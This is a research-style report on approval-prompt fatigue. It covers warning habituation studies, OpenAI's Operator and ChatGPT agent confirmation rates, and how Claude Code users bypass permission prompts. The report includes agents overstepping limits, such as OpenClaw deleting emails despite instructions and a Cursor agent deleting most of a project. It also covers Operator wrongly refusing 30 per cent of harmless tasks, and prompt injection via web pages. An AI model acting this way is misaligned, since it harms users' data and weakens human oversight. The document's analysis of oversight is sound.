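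The 102 students in the analysis saw fewer than five warnings a day on average. At the start they rejected 87 per cent of the risky apps. After three weeks, students whose warnings always looked the same rejected 55 per cent, while those whose warnings kept changing rejected 76 per cent.

In the researchers' statistical model, each additional warning with a fixed appearance lowered the odds of rejecting a risky app by less than 3 per cent, a change a student would hardly notice from one day to the next. Over 71 warnings, the average for the whole experiment, the odds fell by about 85 per cent. At that rate, someone who started out rejecting nearly nine in ten risky apps would end up rejecting little more than half. The odds of rejection were roughly twice as high when a warning about a risky app came after a break of a day or more, though that estimate is imprecise.

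Habituation may not explain the whole decline. Students who rejected an app had to find another one, and nothing bad happened to those who accepted, so some may have stopped bothering. But both groups had the same chores and incentives, so the gap of 21 percentage points between them is good evidence that the look of the warnings mattered. The experiment is less informative about how often people would obey warnings in ordinary life, because the students knew exactly what to look for and more than a third of the warnings they saw were risky.

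### How harmless dialogs affect rare warnings

A person can also become habituated to a warning she has never seen. The brain compares a new dialog with its memory of earlier ones and pays less attention if they are similar enough. Psychologists call this generalization. It is likely in software because Apple, Microsoft and others encourage developers to give all dialogs a consistent look. A request for approval to delete a year of email may therefore look like the hundreds of earlier notices that a download had finished.

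*Trained to accept?* (Böhme and Köpsell, 2010) reports signs that people accept consent dialogs automatically. The field experiment tested 12 versions of a dialog, which differed in wording and presentation, on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. People were more likely to consent the more the dialog resembled an end-user licence agreement, the long legal text that people accept when they install software. Polite requests and buttons that made clear the decision was voluntary lowered the rate of consent. To separate considered answers from automatic ones, Böhme and Köpsell looked at how long people took to answer and whether they opened the online help.

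"Trained to Accept?" concluded that licence agreements had trained people to accept. This is plausible, and the participants, who had installed a privacy tool, were unlikely to be the most careless users. But they already had their habits before the experiment, so it could not show where those habits came from.

In *The Fog of Warnings*, Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019) created the habit of dismissing messages in an experiment. They paid 600 people online to sort pictures of Batman into photographs and animations, with ten seconds for each picture. After each picture, a small box showed the participant's score until they clicked "continue". At one point a simulated Firefox message appeared instead, such as a request for permission to install an add-on. Some participants saw this message after their first picture, before any score box, and others saw it after their fifteenth, when they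 had already dismissed 14 score boxes.

The participants who had dismissed the score boxes paid less attention to the security message and were less likely to choose the safer option. The effect depended on how closely the message resembled the score boxes. The researchers tested whether fatigue was the cause by showing some participants a picture of a yellow duck instead of the security message. Tired people should have responded more slowly to the duck too, and the comparison led the researchers to rule out fatigue.

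The task took about five minutes, and participants believed that a wrong or late answer would cost them money. A follow-up with the same title, *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), added two field experiments and an fMRI experiment. It again found that habituation to ordinary notifications carried over to security warnings, and that the effect was weaker when the warnings looked different or required a different way of responding. According to the article, habituation can carry over even when people can consciously tell a warning from a notification. If so, teaching people to recognise dangerous dialogs will only partly solve the problem.

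### Browser warnings that people heeded

*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) tested the conclusion of many security experts that warnings were useless. It used data on 25.4 million warnings shown in Firefox and Chrome during normal browsing in May and June 2013. Both browsers showed full-page warnings that users could leave or click through. The table gives the share of warnings that users clicked through.

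| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware (the site may infect the computer) | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing (the site may be an imitation that steals passwords) | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate error (the browser cannot confirm the site's identity) | 33.0% | 70.2% |

For five of the six warnings, most people did not click through. Earlier laboratory studies of a similar Firefox certificate warning had found that 55 to 80 per cent did. The wording had changed since then, but the laboratory setting probably affected the results too. In one of those studies, 46 per cent of participants said they had continued because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task.

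The data came only from people who had agreed to share it with the browser's maker, and the Firefox figure for certificate errors is based on about 11,000 warnings, all shown to users of test versions. Still, the sample would have to be very biased for rates of 7 or 9 per cent to be consistent with everybody ignoring warnings.

Users clicked through Chrome's certificate warnings much more often than Firefox's. One reason may be that Firefox remembered exceptions and Chrome didn't. Akhawe and Felt imagine a user who turns back from one site with a faulty certificate and visits a second one nine times. Firefox warns her twice and she clicks through once, a rate of 50 per cent. Chrome warns her ten times and she clicks through nine times, a rate of 90 per cent, although she has visited the same sites. This is a reason to be cautious about approval rates in general, since they depend on whether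 the software repeats questions the user has already answered.

Firefox also required three clicks to get past a certificate warning, while Chrome required one. Akhawe and Felt doubted that this explained the difference. In Firefox, 84 per cent of the people who made the first two clicks also made the third, and Chrome's malware warning took more clicks than Firefox's but stopped fewer people. Extra clicks apparently do little to stop people who have already decided to continue.

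Of the Chrome users who clicked through a certificate warning, 47 per cent did so within 1.5 seconds, and 47 per cent of those who turned back did so within 3.5 seconds. Users clicked through 82 per cent of warnings about the most common certificate error and 57 per cent of warnings about expired certificates, which were rarer. They also clicked through the common warning faster. Akhawe and Felt took this as a sign of warning fatigue, though the different errors may also have appeared on different kinds of sites.

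People clicked Chrome's "Help me understand" button on only 1.6 per cent of certificate warnings. A designer who puts an important detail behind a similar button can assume that almost nobody will see it.

Technical knowledge did not reliably make people more cautious. Linux users, who are probably more technical on average, clicked through 35 per cent of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 9 per cent for Windows users. They may have been confident they could recognise a fake site, or just curious.

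### When ignoring warnings is rational

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in *So Long, and No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009) that people who ignore security advice are often making a sensible choice. He compared the harm that advice could prevent with the time it takes to follow it. He estimated that if people spent one minute a day checking web addresses for signs of phishing, their time would be worth about a hundred times as much as all the losses from phishing. He also argued that practically all certificate warnings were false alarms.

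The same comparison works for a single kind of prompt. Suppose reading a prompt takes 10 seconds and the user's time is worth €30 an hour, so each reading costs about 8 cents. Approving a harmful prompt costs her €200, and reading catches half of the harmful ones. For every harmful prompt that comes up, reading therefore saves her €100 on average. Whether this is worth it depends on how many harmless prompts she has to read along the way. (The figures are invented.)

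| Share of prompts that are harmful | Cost of reading them all, per harmful prompt | Average loss prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | €42 | €100 |
| 1 in 1,200 | €100 | €100 |
| 1 in 5,000 | €417 | €100 |

If 1 prompt in 500 is harmful, she should read them. If 1 in 5,000 is, being careful loses her more than €300 worth of time for each harmful prompt. If the designer could make the software drop nine-tenths of the harmless prompts and keep all the harmful ones, the rate would go from 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 500, and reading would be worthwhile again. Windows 7 and the advice to hide low-risk Android permissions both aimed at this. It works only if the software can identify harmless prompts accurately.

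Instead of reading a prompt in full or ignoring it, a user can glance at it for a second. Each glance costs less than a cent. If glancing catches a quarter of the harmful prompts, it saves an average of €50 per harmful prompt. Even if only 1 prompt in 5,000 is harmful, 5,000 glances cost €42. This is a good reason to put the most important fact, such as the sum of money or the word "delete", where people will see it in a second.

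Herley's argument has limits. The user seldom knows the figures, and she may not be the one who suffers most from a mistake. An employee who lets malware into the office network loses an afternoon, while her employer may lose far more. Ignoring the prompt could therefore be rational for her even if it is a terrible decision for the company.

The browser data fit the economic account fairly well. Nearly all malware and phishing warnings were correct, and most people obeyed them. Certificate warnings were often false alarms, and Chrome users clicked through 70 per cent of them, compared with 23 per cent of malware warnings. The number of warnings people saw may not explain much of this gap. Dividing Chrome's warnings by the number of browsers that showed them gives about 2.8 malware warnings and 3.7 certificate warnings per browser in roughly a month, a relatively small difference. The malware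 warning may also have looked more frightening.

Changing a warning's colour should not affect a user who is deciding rationally whether to read it. In the app store experiment, the group with changing warnings rejected many more risky apps than the other group, though both faced the same risks and inconvenience. So habituation must account for part of people's behaviour. A rational choice can also lead to habituation. A user may reasonably decide that a certain kind of prompt is not worth reading, then stop noticing when one is different after a few months of dismissing them.

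### Applying this to an agent's prompts

An AI agent's prompts vary more than most security warnings. One may be for moving a meeting and the next for sending a message. But changing the text inside a familiar box may not be enough to keep people alert. The permissions in the app store experiment also varied from app to app, and adherence still fell steeply when the warning looked the same. Vance and colleagues cite an earlier online experiment in which people saw the same dialog many times in quick succession before its message changed. Only 14 per cent noticed the change immediately.

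An agent's request to "Move the meeting with Jane to three o'clock" is much easier to judge than the app permission "Read phone state and identity", which fewer than 5 per cent of Android users in the survey fully understood. The user knows Jane and knows what they asked the agent to do. The request loses this advantage if it shows only a tool name and an event number.

Browser warnings usually concern websites that the user has no particular reason to trust. An agent's proposal comes from software the user chose, which may have done the same job well for weeks. The warning studies offer little evidence about how this difference affects people, and the app store experiment deliberately used little-known apps so that trust in a brand would not influence the students. People will probably approve an agent's proposals more readily than requests from an unfamiliar source, whether their trust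 is well founded or has turned into complacency.

Refusing an agent's next step can also leave someone with a half-finished job to complete herself, whereas someone who turns back from a phishing site usually loses nothing she needed. In this respect an approval prompt is closer to the Android permission list, which people had to accept to get an app they had already decided to install.

The number of prompts may be the most worrying difference. The students saw fewer than five warnings a day and had every night to recover. An agent that asks before each step can produce that many in a few minutes, with no break. Nobody can calculate from the phone experiment how fast attention would fall with such an agent, but there is little reason to think it would fall more slowly.

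A designer could apply the findings on generalization by giving dangerous actions a distinct dialog. For example, moving a meeting might take one click in a small grey box, while deleting a mailbox opens a full page where the user must type the number of messages she is about to lose. She would have no habit of dismissing that page as long as the agent rarely showed it.

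## Operator and ChatGPT agent, models trained to ask before acting

In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, an agent whose model had to recognise for itself when to ask the user for approval. Operator was an early attempt to give a chatbot its own browser, so that it could fill in forms and order things on ordinary websites. In the launch demonstration, a user uploaded a photo of a handwritten shopping list and asked Operator to buy everything on it from the delivery service Instacart, according to Axios' *OpenAI's new Operator will do web tasks for you* (2025).

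At first, only Pro subscribers in the United States could use Operator. In July 2025 OpenAI built Operator's browser into ChatGPT and called the result ChatGPT agent. Plus subscribers, who paid $20 a month compared with $200 for Pro, could also use it, according to the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*.

OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describes the model behind Operator. The model processed a screenshot of the browser, chose the next step, and clicked, scrolled or typed with a virtual mouse and keyboard. It repeated this with a new screenshot each time until it had finished the task or needed the user.

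### Buying a pair of shoes

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the company's safety report on the product, uses buying shoes as an example of a task that needs safeguards. Suppose a user asks Operator to buy black trainers in size 39. The table follows the purchase to the checkout, including a search of her mailbox for a discount code.

| Stage | What happens | What triggers the stop |
|---|---|---|
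| Finding the shoes and putting them in the basket | Operator acts alone | Nothing |
| Opening her mailbox for the code | She has to watch | The website |
| Signing in to the shop | She takes over the browser | The model |
| Entering her card details | She takes over again | The model |
| Placing the order | Operator asks for confirmation in the chat | The model |

In takeover mode, the user controlled the browser herself and Operator took no screenshots of what she entered, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025). This kept her password from the model. It also showed her the page, so she might notice a mistake such as a second pair of shoes in the basket. But ChatGPT agent kept its cookies between sessions, and many shops save card details, so she may have nothing to type on a second purchase from the same shop. The agent's request for confirmation is then the only pause before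 the shop charges her.

Watch mode applied to sites where a mistake could do more harm, such as email and financial services. If the user became inactive or left the page, Operator paused and showed a box with two options, "Keep paused" and "Monitor task". The software could detect the user's presence but not whether they were paying attention.

Having to watch an agent also removes much of its appeal. The reviewer in Platformer's *OpenAI launches its agent* asked Operator to find walking tours in London and said it would have been easy to leave the tab and do something else while it worked.

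### Why the model can fail to ask

OpenAI trained Operator's model to ask for confirmation before actions with effects outside the browser, such as placing an order or sending an email. These confirmations also gave the user a chance to stop an action induced by malicious text on a web page. At each step, the model had to predict from a screenshot whether the next click would have an effect outside the browser. If a shop labeled the button that places the order "Continue", like the two buttons before it, the model could wrongly predict that the button led to another page of options and place the order without asking.

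With an enforced gate, such as an "ask" rule in Claude Code, the software blocks every action of a certain kind until the user allows it, whatever the model has decided.

Such a gate is harder to build for a browser. A call to a calendar tool has a name, such as update_event, which software can check against a rule. Operator's actions were clicks and keystrokes, and simple software can't easily distinguish a click that opens a size chart from one that spends $90. Requiring approval for every click would interrupt the user dozens of times per purchase, and she would soon stop reading the requests.

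Software can easily read a web address, so OpenAI could block certain websites outright, including many gambling sites. Watch mode probably worked similarly, because it depended on the site and on whether the user was present, and the model could not tell from its screenshots whether the user was there.

A trained model can recognise a purchase on a website nobody has written a rule for, and it can let harmless clicks through without asking. But its behaviour may change with the wording of a request. In one of OpenAI's test tasks, the prompt gave the model full authority to act and added, "I won't be watching so please don't ask for confirmation." That sentence would have no effect on an enforced gate. Telling a model to ask also doesn't guarantee that it will. OpenClaw, an agent, deleted emails despite an instruction to check first.

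### How often the models asked

OpenAI first tested the model without safeguards on 100 requests like those it expected from users, such as making purchases and managing email. The model made 13 mistakes that caused some nuisance, eight of which the user could have reversed within a few minutes. The other five were harder to undo or possibly serious: the model emailed the wrong person, set a medication reminder for the wrong date, ordered the wrong item from a food delivery service, and twice removed the labels from a large number of emails.

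OpenAI then tested whether the finished model asked for confirmation when it should have, using 607 tasks from 20 categories of risky action. OpenAI's examples of risky actions include making financial transactions, sending emails and deleting calendar events. On average, the model asked in 92 per cent of the cases where it should have.

Confirmation recall is the fraction of cases needing confirmation in which the model asked for it. If every task counted equally, the model asked in about 558 of the 607 tasks and failed to ask in 49. Its recall of 0.92 means that 80 of every 1,000 actions that need confirmation go ahead without it.

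In May 2025 OpenAI replaced Operator's model with a newer one based on o3. It repeated the test and reported in an addendum to the o3 system card that recall had risen to 94 per cent (OpenAI, 2025). The new model asked before every financial transaction in the test.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), published in July, reports a recall of 91.0 per cent for ChatGPT agent. It lists the two versions of Operator at 90.8 and 92.1 per cent, slightly below their earlier figures. OpenAI does not explain the difference, so comparisons are safer within a single round of testing.

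| Test | System | Recall | Unconfirmed actions per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Operator, original model | 92% | 80 |
| May 2025 | Operator, o3 model | 94% | 60 |
| July 2025 | Operator, original model | 90.8% | 92 |
| July 2025 | Operator, o3 model | 92.1% | 79 |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent, all relevant actions | 91.0% | 90 |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent, editing permissions | 100.0% | Under 1 |
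| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent, high-stakes messages | 99.9% | About 1 |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent, financial transactions | 100.0% | Under 1 |

The last three rows are the actions OpenAI reported as critical. "Editing permissions" includes changing who can open a document in cloud storage. If these results hold up in real use, the model's failures will mostly involve less serious actions, as a designer would want. However, the three categories don't include deletion, and a deleted mailbox can be as hard to recover as a payment.

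OpenAI also considers the 91.0 per cent an underestimate, because many of the recorded failures were errors in the test. If half of the failures were test errors, the true rate of unconfirmed actions would be 45 per 1,000 instead of 90.

OpenAI did not publish the number of tasks behind the critical results, and a perfect score means little if the test was small. If a model asks every time in n independent tests, its real failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. That means up to 30 failures per 1,000 actions if there were 100 tests, or up to 3 if there were 1,000. The 99.9 per cent for high-stakes messages probably comes from at least about 670 attempts, since a single failure in fewer attempts would have rounded to 99.8 per cent or less.

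### Whether the user catches the mistake

OpenAI estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from the model's mistakes by about 90 per cent. That is close to the model's recall in asking for confirmation, which is what one would expect if users caught nearly every mistake they were asked about. But the tests measured only whether the model asked, not whether users read the question.

The five more serious mistakes per 100 requests amount to 50 per 1,000. If r is the recall and c is the share of mistakes the user catches when the model asks, 50 × (1 − r × c) mistakes remain.

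| Share of mistakes the user catches when asked | Mistakes left per 1,000 requests, recall of 92% | Mistakes left per 1,000 requests, recall of 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 | 0 |
| 50% | 27 | 25 |
| 10% | 45 | 45 |

If the user catches half the mistakes, a model that always asks prevents only two more per 1,000 requests than OpenAI's first version. If she caught three-quarters of them instead, she would prevent about 11 more, even with the same model. In the app store experiment, students who kept seeing the same warning ended up rejecting little more than half of the risky apps, so the middle row is not especially pessimistic.

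This calculation is rough. Five mistakes are a small sample, and OpenAI might not have required confirmation for all of them. The formula also assumes that the model is no more likely to skip asking for confirmation when it is making a mistake. It may be more likely to, because misreading a page can cause it both to choose the wrong button and to fail to ask first.

The user also relies on the model to word the question. In one of OpenAI's examples, Operator said it had selected all the emails under a certain label and was about to delete them, and asked whether it should proceed. If the model has misunderstood which emails are on the screen, its question will probably repeat the mistake. The user can check the browser, but it is easier to type a quick "yes" in the chat. A prompt that displays the actual tool call at least shows what the software is about to run.

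Recall also doesn't measure how often the model asks unnecessarily. A model that asked before every click would have a recall of 100 per cent and would be unbearable to use. To show whether this is a problem, OpenAI would also have to publish the precision, the share of the model's questions that were needed, but neither system card gives it for confirmations. Without that figure, nobody can estimate how many unnecessary questions a user answers for each necessary one, which determines whether reading them is worth her time.

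In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), a software developer, OpenAI warned that people might use Operator in new ways after its release and run into different kinds of mistakes. The company also said that many of its safeguards rely on machine learning models.

### What changed with ChatGPT agent

ChatGPT agent could do far more than Operator. Besides the browser, it had a terminal for running code and could read from connected apps such as Google Drive. OpenAI acknowledged that the extra tools and larger number of users raised the overall risk, according to Process Excellence Network's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT agent that performs complex, multistep tasks*.

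To compensate, OpenAI turned off ChatGPT's memory for the new agent at launch and limited the terminal's internet use to downloading images and certain datasets. Watch mode stayed much the same. Once the agent entered a sensitive site, such as the user's mailbox, watch mode stayed on for the rest of the task and paused the agent if the user became inactive or left the conversation.

Both products were supposed to refuse some tasks, such as transferring money between accounts, even if the user was willing to confirm them. ChatGPT agent did this less reliably, refusing 89 per cent of high-stakes financial tasks, compared with 92 per cent for the original Operator and 98 per cent for the o3 version it replaced. The user should still have had a chance to stop most of the transfers it attempted, since it reliably asked before financial transactions.

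In OpenAI's tests, the original Operator wrongly refused 30 per cent of harmless tasks. The May update, which moved Operator to o3, cut that to 13 per cent. The updated version also asked for confirmation slightly more often when it should have.

The AI Agent Index notes that the user's control was also limited because ChatGPT agent could ask for feedback and then, in some cases, continue without an answer. The index lists checking out a shopping basket as requiring the user's input, so an unanswered question there should have stopped the purchase.

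### What replaced them

By October 2026 both products were gone. OpenAI had closed the Operator website, and its help page *ChatGPT agent* listed the later product as no longer available and directed readers to ChatGPT Work, an agent for longer tasks that OpenAI had introduced in July 2026. The removal surprised some subscribers. In *Agent mode menu disappeared after recent performance issues (Plus plan)*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, Bradleycooper asked why the company had removed the feature without notice.

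ChatGPT Work also has a browser on a remote computer, but at first it could use only public websites that did not require a login or payment. Another user in the same thread complained that it could open LinkedIn but could not continue when it had to sign in. In August OpenAI added support for some websites that require a login, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*. The user now enters her password in a secure form, and the model does not see the password.

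OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes two separate checks. The first is permission to visit a new website. ChatGPT asks the user by default, but the user can let it approve addresses that seem safe or, against OpenAI's advice, allow every site. Software can enforce this permission by checking the address. The second check is a confirmation before a consequential action, such as a payment, even on a site the user has allowed. OpenAI says ChatGPT "is designed to" request these confirmations, so they may depend on the model recognising what it is about to do.

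The instructions for the new browser do not mention watch mode. According to them, the user can close her computer while ChatGPT works, and it will pause when it needs her. Dots, the always-on agents that OpenAI introduced in September 2026, also keep working between conversations. If the user is away when the question about the shoes arrives, she may have to judge the order from a short message on her phone, without having seen any of the earlier steps.

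Many users prefer fewer approval requests. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that more than 70 per cent of people using ChatGPT's health feature let it use their connected data without asking each time. OpenAI then made this the default for new connections, unless the user had chosen a stricter setting for all plugins. ChatGPT still asks before a sensitive action, such as emailing a running partner a training plan based on the user's health data.

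## What developers do with approval prompts in Claude Code

Anthropic has published figures, mostly from ordinary work, on how people answer the approval prompts in Claude Code, its coding agent. Developers approve nearly every request and often turn the prompts off. They may do this because they have come to trust the agent and now supervise it in other ways, or because they are tired of the prompts and no longer read them.

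### The default and the ways around it

Until August 2026, Claude Code normally asked before changing a file or running a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), but it could read and search files without asking. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls this default "purposefully conservative" and says it kept developers from starting a large task and walking away. New sessions now usually start in auto mode, where a second model checks the actions, but Anthropic's figures mostly describe what people did before the change.

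One instruction can lead to many approval requests. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions, in which an instruction led to about ten actions on average. Some of these actions only read files, but a developer who asks the agent to fix a bug might still have to approve three file changes, two test runs and a package installation.

A developer can avoid approval prompts by choosing "don't ask again" or by writing allow-rules by hand in a settings file. She can also turn on a mode called "accept edits", which lets the agent edit files in the project folder without asking. According to Anthropic, this mode also covers some common file commands in that folder, including the one that deletes files, which a developer might not expect from the name.

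Developers can easily write a rule that allows more than it seems to. A rule for "npm test" lets the agent run the project's tests, but a rule for every command that begins with "python" allows practically anything, because a Python program can delete files or send data over the internet.

To use bypass mode, a developer has to enable it when she starts Claude Code, for example with an option called "dangerously skip permissions". The first time, she must also accept responsibility, in a dialog, for what the agent does without permission checks. Later sessions skip the dialog. Anthropic recommends bypass mode only for isolated environments where the agent cannot damage her system. Even in bypass mode, Claude Code tries to catch a few especially destructive commands, such as one that deletes her home directory. Developers can turn off that protection too, with a setting named "even more dangerously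 skip permissions".

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written an allow-rule for shell commands by June 2026, a share that was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Five per cent allowed every command, and another 43 per cent had rules for programs such as Python that have much the same effect. It is unclear whether these two figures are percentages of all active users or only of those with a rule, so the share who had effectively given the agent free use of the shell could be nearly half or about a quarter.

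A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, and 62 per cent of users had at some point either used it or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. That 62 per cent includes developers who only wanted to stop approving each run of their test suite and others who wanted no prompts at all.

### More automatic approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (18 February 2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40 per cent.

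More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for users with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, it asks a question or the user stops it.

Anthropic concludes that as people gain experience, they stop approving each action in advance and instead let Claude work, stepping in when something goes wrong. If so, a developer who turns off the prompts may be overseeing the agent as closely as before. The Decoder, a news site about AI, was more sceptical and wrote that experienced users, who interrupt Claude in about 9 per cent of turns, "don't intervene much more often" than beginners.

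Part of the increase may simply result from turning off the prompts. A user who dislikes a proposed command can click "No" if Claude Code asks her, but otherwise she has to interrupt it. Suppose each turn contains three prompts and she refuses 3 per cent of them. She refuses something in about 9 per cent of turns and interrupts in another 5 per cent, so she stops the agent in up to 14 per cent of turns. If she then turns off the prompts and interrupts in 9 per cent of turns, her interruptions have nearly doubled, but she stops the agent less often than before. (The number of prompts per turn is invented.)

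The reasons for interrupting also matter. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions, and these were the most common reasons:

| Why the user interrupted | Share |
|---|---|
| To provide missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step herself | 7% |
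| The user changed the requirements | 5% |

Some corrections, and some cases of Claude "doing too much", may have been attempts to stop overreach, but most of the reasons for interrupting concern getting the work done. An interruption shows that the user was paying some attention, but not necessarily that she was looking for dangerous actions.

The most experienced people in the study were also unusually heavy users. The study covered accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the time of publication had averaged about five a day. People who never came to trust the agent had probably stopped using it well before reaching 750 sessions. The rate of automatic approval could therefore rise with experience because cautious people leave, even if nobody who stays changes their habits.

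Anthropic mentions other explanations. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which require more of their input. New users start with the prompts on, so some of the shift may be people changing the settings to what they wanted all along. The company also warns that supervision may develop differently outside programming, where users can't simply run a test to see whether the result works.

The longest turns also grew. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, while the median stayed at about 45 seconds. The growth was smooth across model releases, so better models were probably not the only cause. Anthropic suggests that growing trust among heavy users contributed. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users doubled.

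Turn length is poor evidence of how closely users monitor an agent, since a user could watch every step of a 45-minute turn or be away for all of it. Results from Anthropic's staff are better evidence that users' trust is well founded. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But these users work for the company that makes Claude Code, and Claude judged whether the tasks had succeeded.

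### What a 97 per cent approval rate can show

Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) that users accepted 93 per cent of permission prompts, and that so much clicking leads to approval fatigue. In August it put the rate at 97 per cent. It acknowledged that most prompts were probably for safe, routine commands, but said such a high rate suggested many users were approving them reflexively.

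As with User Account Control in Windows Vista, the approval rate cannot show whether developers read the prompts if nearly all requests are harmless. Suppose a careful reader would refuse 5 requests in every 1,000. A developer who reads every prompt and refuses only those 5 approves 99.5 per cent, while one who approves everything unread approves 100 per cent.

People also refuse harmless requests, perhaps because they have thought of a better approach or want to run the command themselves. The four imaginary users below each approve 970 of 1,000 requests.

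| User | Bad requests | Bad requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything, reliable agent | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Reads nothing, reliable agent | 5 | 0 | 30 |
| Reads everything, unreliable agent | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Reads half, unreliable agent | 60 | 30 | 0 |

Nobody knows how many of Claude Code's approval requests in real use a careful user would refuse. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 per cent of the actions agents took through its API, the service companies use to build products on Claude, were irreversible. This is only a rough guide to what users would refuse, because they may not want some reversible actions and may have asked for some irreversible ones, such as sending an email.

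The rise from 93 to 97 per cent is also hard to interpret. Refusals fell by more than half in about five months. Users may have become less careful, but newer models may also have proposed fewer commands worth refusing.

Allow-rules also affect the approval rate. They remove prompts for the commands people approve most readily, which should lower the rate for the remaining prompts. People still approve 97 per cent of those, which is weak evidence of approval fatigue. The figure also excludes most actions in bypass mode, where Claude Code shows almost no prompts.

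Users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents, 13 times the rate for individual requests. Anthropic sees this as a sign that they scrutinise plans more, but a plan also gives them much more to disagree with. Anthropic also found that in a typical session, people make about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do and only 20 per cent of those about how to do it. A developer may have firm views on how a login page should work but none on which command Claude uses to list files.

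Rejecting a plan is also a milder step than refusing a command. The user chooses "No, keep planning" and then tells Claude what to change. Some of the 39 per cent will be plans that the user broadly liked and wanted to improve. Many of these users asked for a plan because they wanted to review it, and they see it at a natural pause in the work, whereas a request to run a command may be the thirtieth in an hour.

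A user has good reason to read a plan closely, because it may be her last chance to object before the agent starts. When she approves one, she can choose whether Claude Code continues in auto mode or asks about each edit. In a session with bypass mode enabled, it offers to continue with no further prompts.

To find out whether people still check requests before approving them, researchers need to know how often people approve requests they should refuse. In a test, Anthropic planted dangerous commands among the approval prompts. Paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands, which fits fatigue better than careful supervision.

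All these usage figures come from Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, and outsiders cannot check them. Anthropic has also changed how it interprets them. In February it described experienced users as active supervisors and argued that requiring approval of every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". In August, when it announced that automated review would replace the prompts by default, it suggested that many users were approving them reflexively. Both interpretations support having fewer mandatory prompts, which makes the product more convenient. Either could still be right, and Anthropic published several of the caveats itself, but its counts are more reliable than its explanations for them.

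### What developers say about their habits

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 developers, 12 of whom used Claude Code, between June and August 2026. They then surveyed 115 more about coding agents in general. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 per cent said they skimmed them and 20.6 per cent said they approved them by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

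A third of the participants said they had become less careful over time. The researchers think this is probably an underestimate, since people were describing their own behaviour. The participants were also volunteers, many recruited through professional contacts and social media, so people with strong opinions about agents may have been more likely to take part.

Most respondents said they read some requests more carefully than others. About 77 per cent said they looked more closely when an agent asked to write or delete something or gain extra privileges, and 64 per cent did so when a request was unexpected. If they really behave this way, a developer could approve 97 per cent of requests and still stop most of the dangerous ones. Approval rates for each type of command would help to test this.

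The survey partly supports the idea that people supervise agents in other ways. About 69 per cent of respondents said they interrupted, redirected or stopped the agent as it worked, and 52 per cent checked the result at the end, but 40 per cent let it run with little monitoring. Developers can also get as tired of monitoring an agent as of approving its actions, since 42 per cent sometimes cut short or skipped reading its reasoning because of lack of time, fatigue or too much information.

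Time pressure can make people skip checks even if they don't trust the agent and aren't tired of its prompts. One interviewee described having three hours to deliver something, so they had the agent generate the code, then tested and shipped it without reading anything. Another often approved requests without much thought because they were rushing to finish.

One interviewee, P03, fits both explanations. P03's trust sounds well founded, since P03 looks at which tools and scripts the agent uses, pays less attention after it has performed reliably several times, and relaxes when a sandbox limits what it can reach. But P03 also said there were too many requests to go through them all, and that after seeing similar ones for a while, "I stopped caring". With the prompts bypassed, P03 was no longer sure what the agent was doing.

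Trust and fatigue probably reinforce each other in people like P03. Checking seems less necessary after each good result and more annoying after each extra prompt. By the time they turn off the prompts, they may not know whether trust or fatigue mattered more. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a sign that the user wants the software to approve the same thing in future.

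### Reports of damaged files

For *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing their access to files. "YOLO", short for "you only live once", is developers' slang for running an agent without approval prompts. Most of the reports came from GitHub, and 97 concerned Claude Code. In total, 158 reports described harm, 49 demonstrated a way to attack an agent, and 83 pointed out a weakness that had not yet caused damage.

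Problems with the user's review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the approval prompt did not give the user enough information to judge the action. Six reports involved both. Mistakes by the model contributed to 168 reports, and failures of the software around it to 218, so the user's review was often not the only problem.

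One user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90 per cent of the project. The user had needed the permission for one job, but it stayed in force afterwards.

Even a rested, suspicious user could read every character of some approval prompts and still not know what they were approving, so trust or fatigue need not explain why someone approves them. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code is in that file. When someone asked OpenAI's Codex to replace one word in a file, Codex asked for approval of a long line of code that checked whether the file existed, changed the word and searched for the result. It also offered not to ask again about the editing command, which can change other files too.

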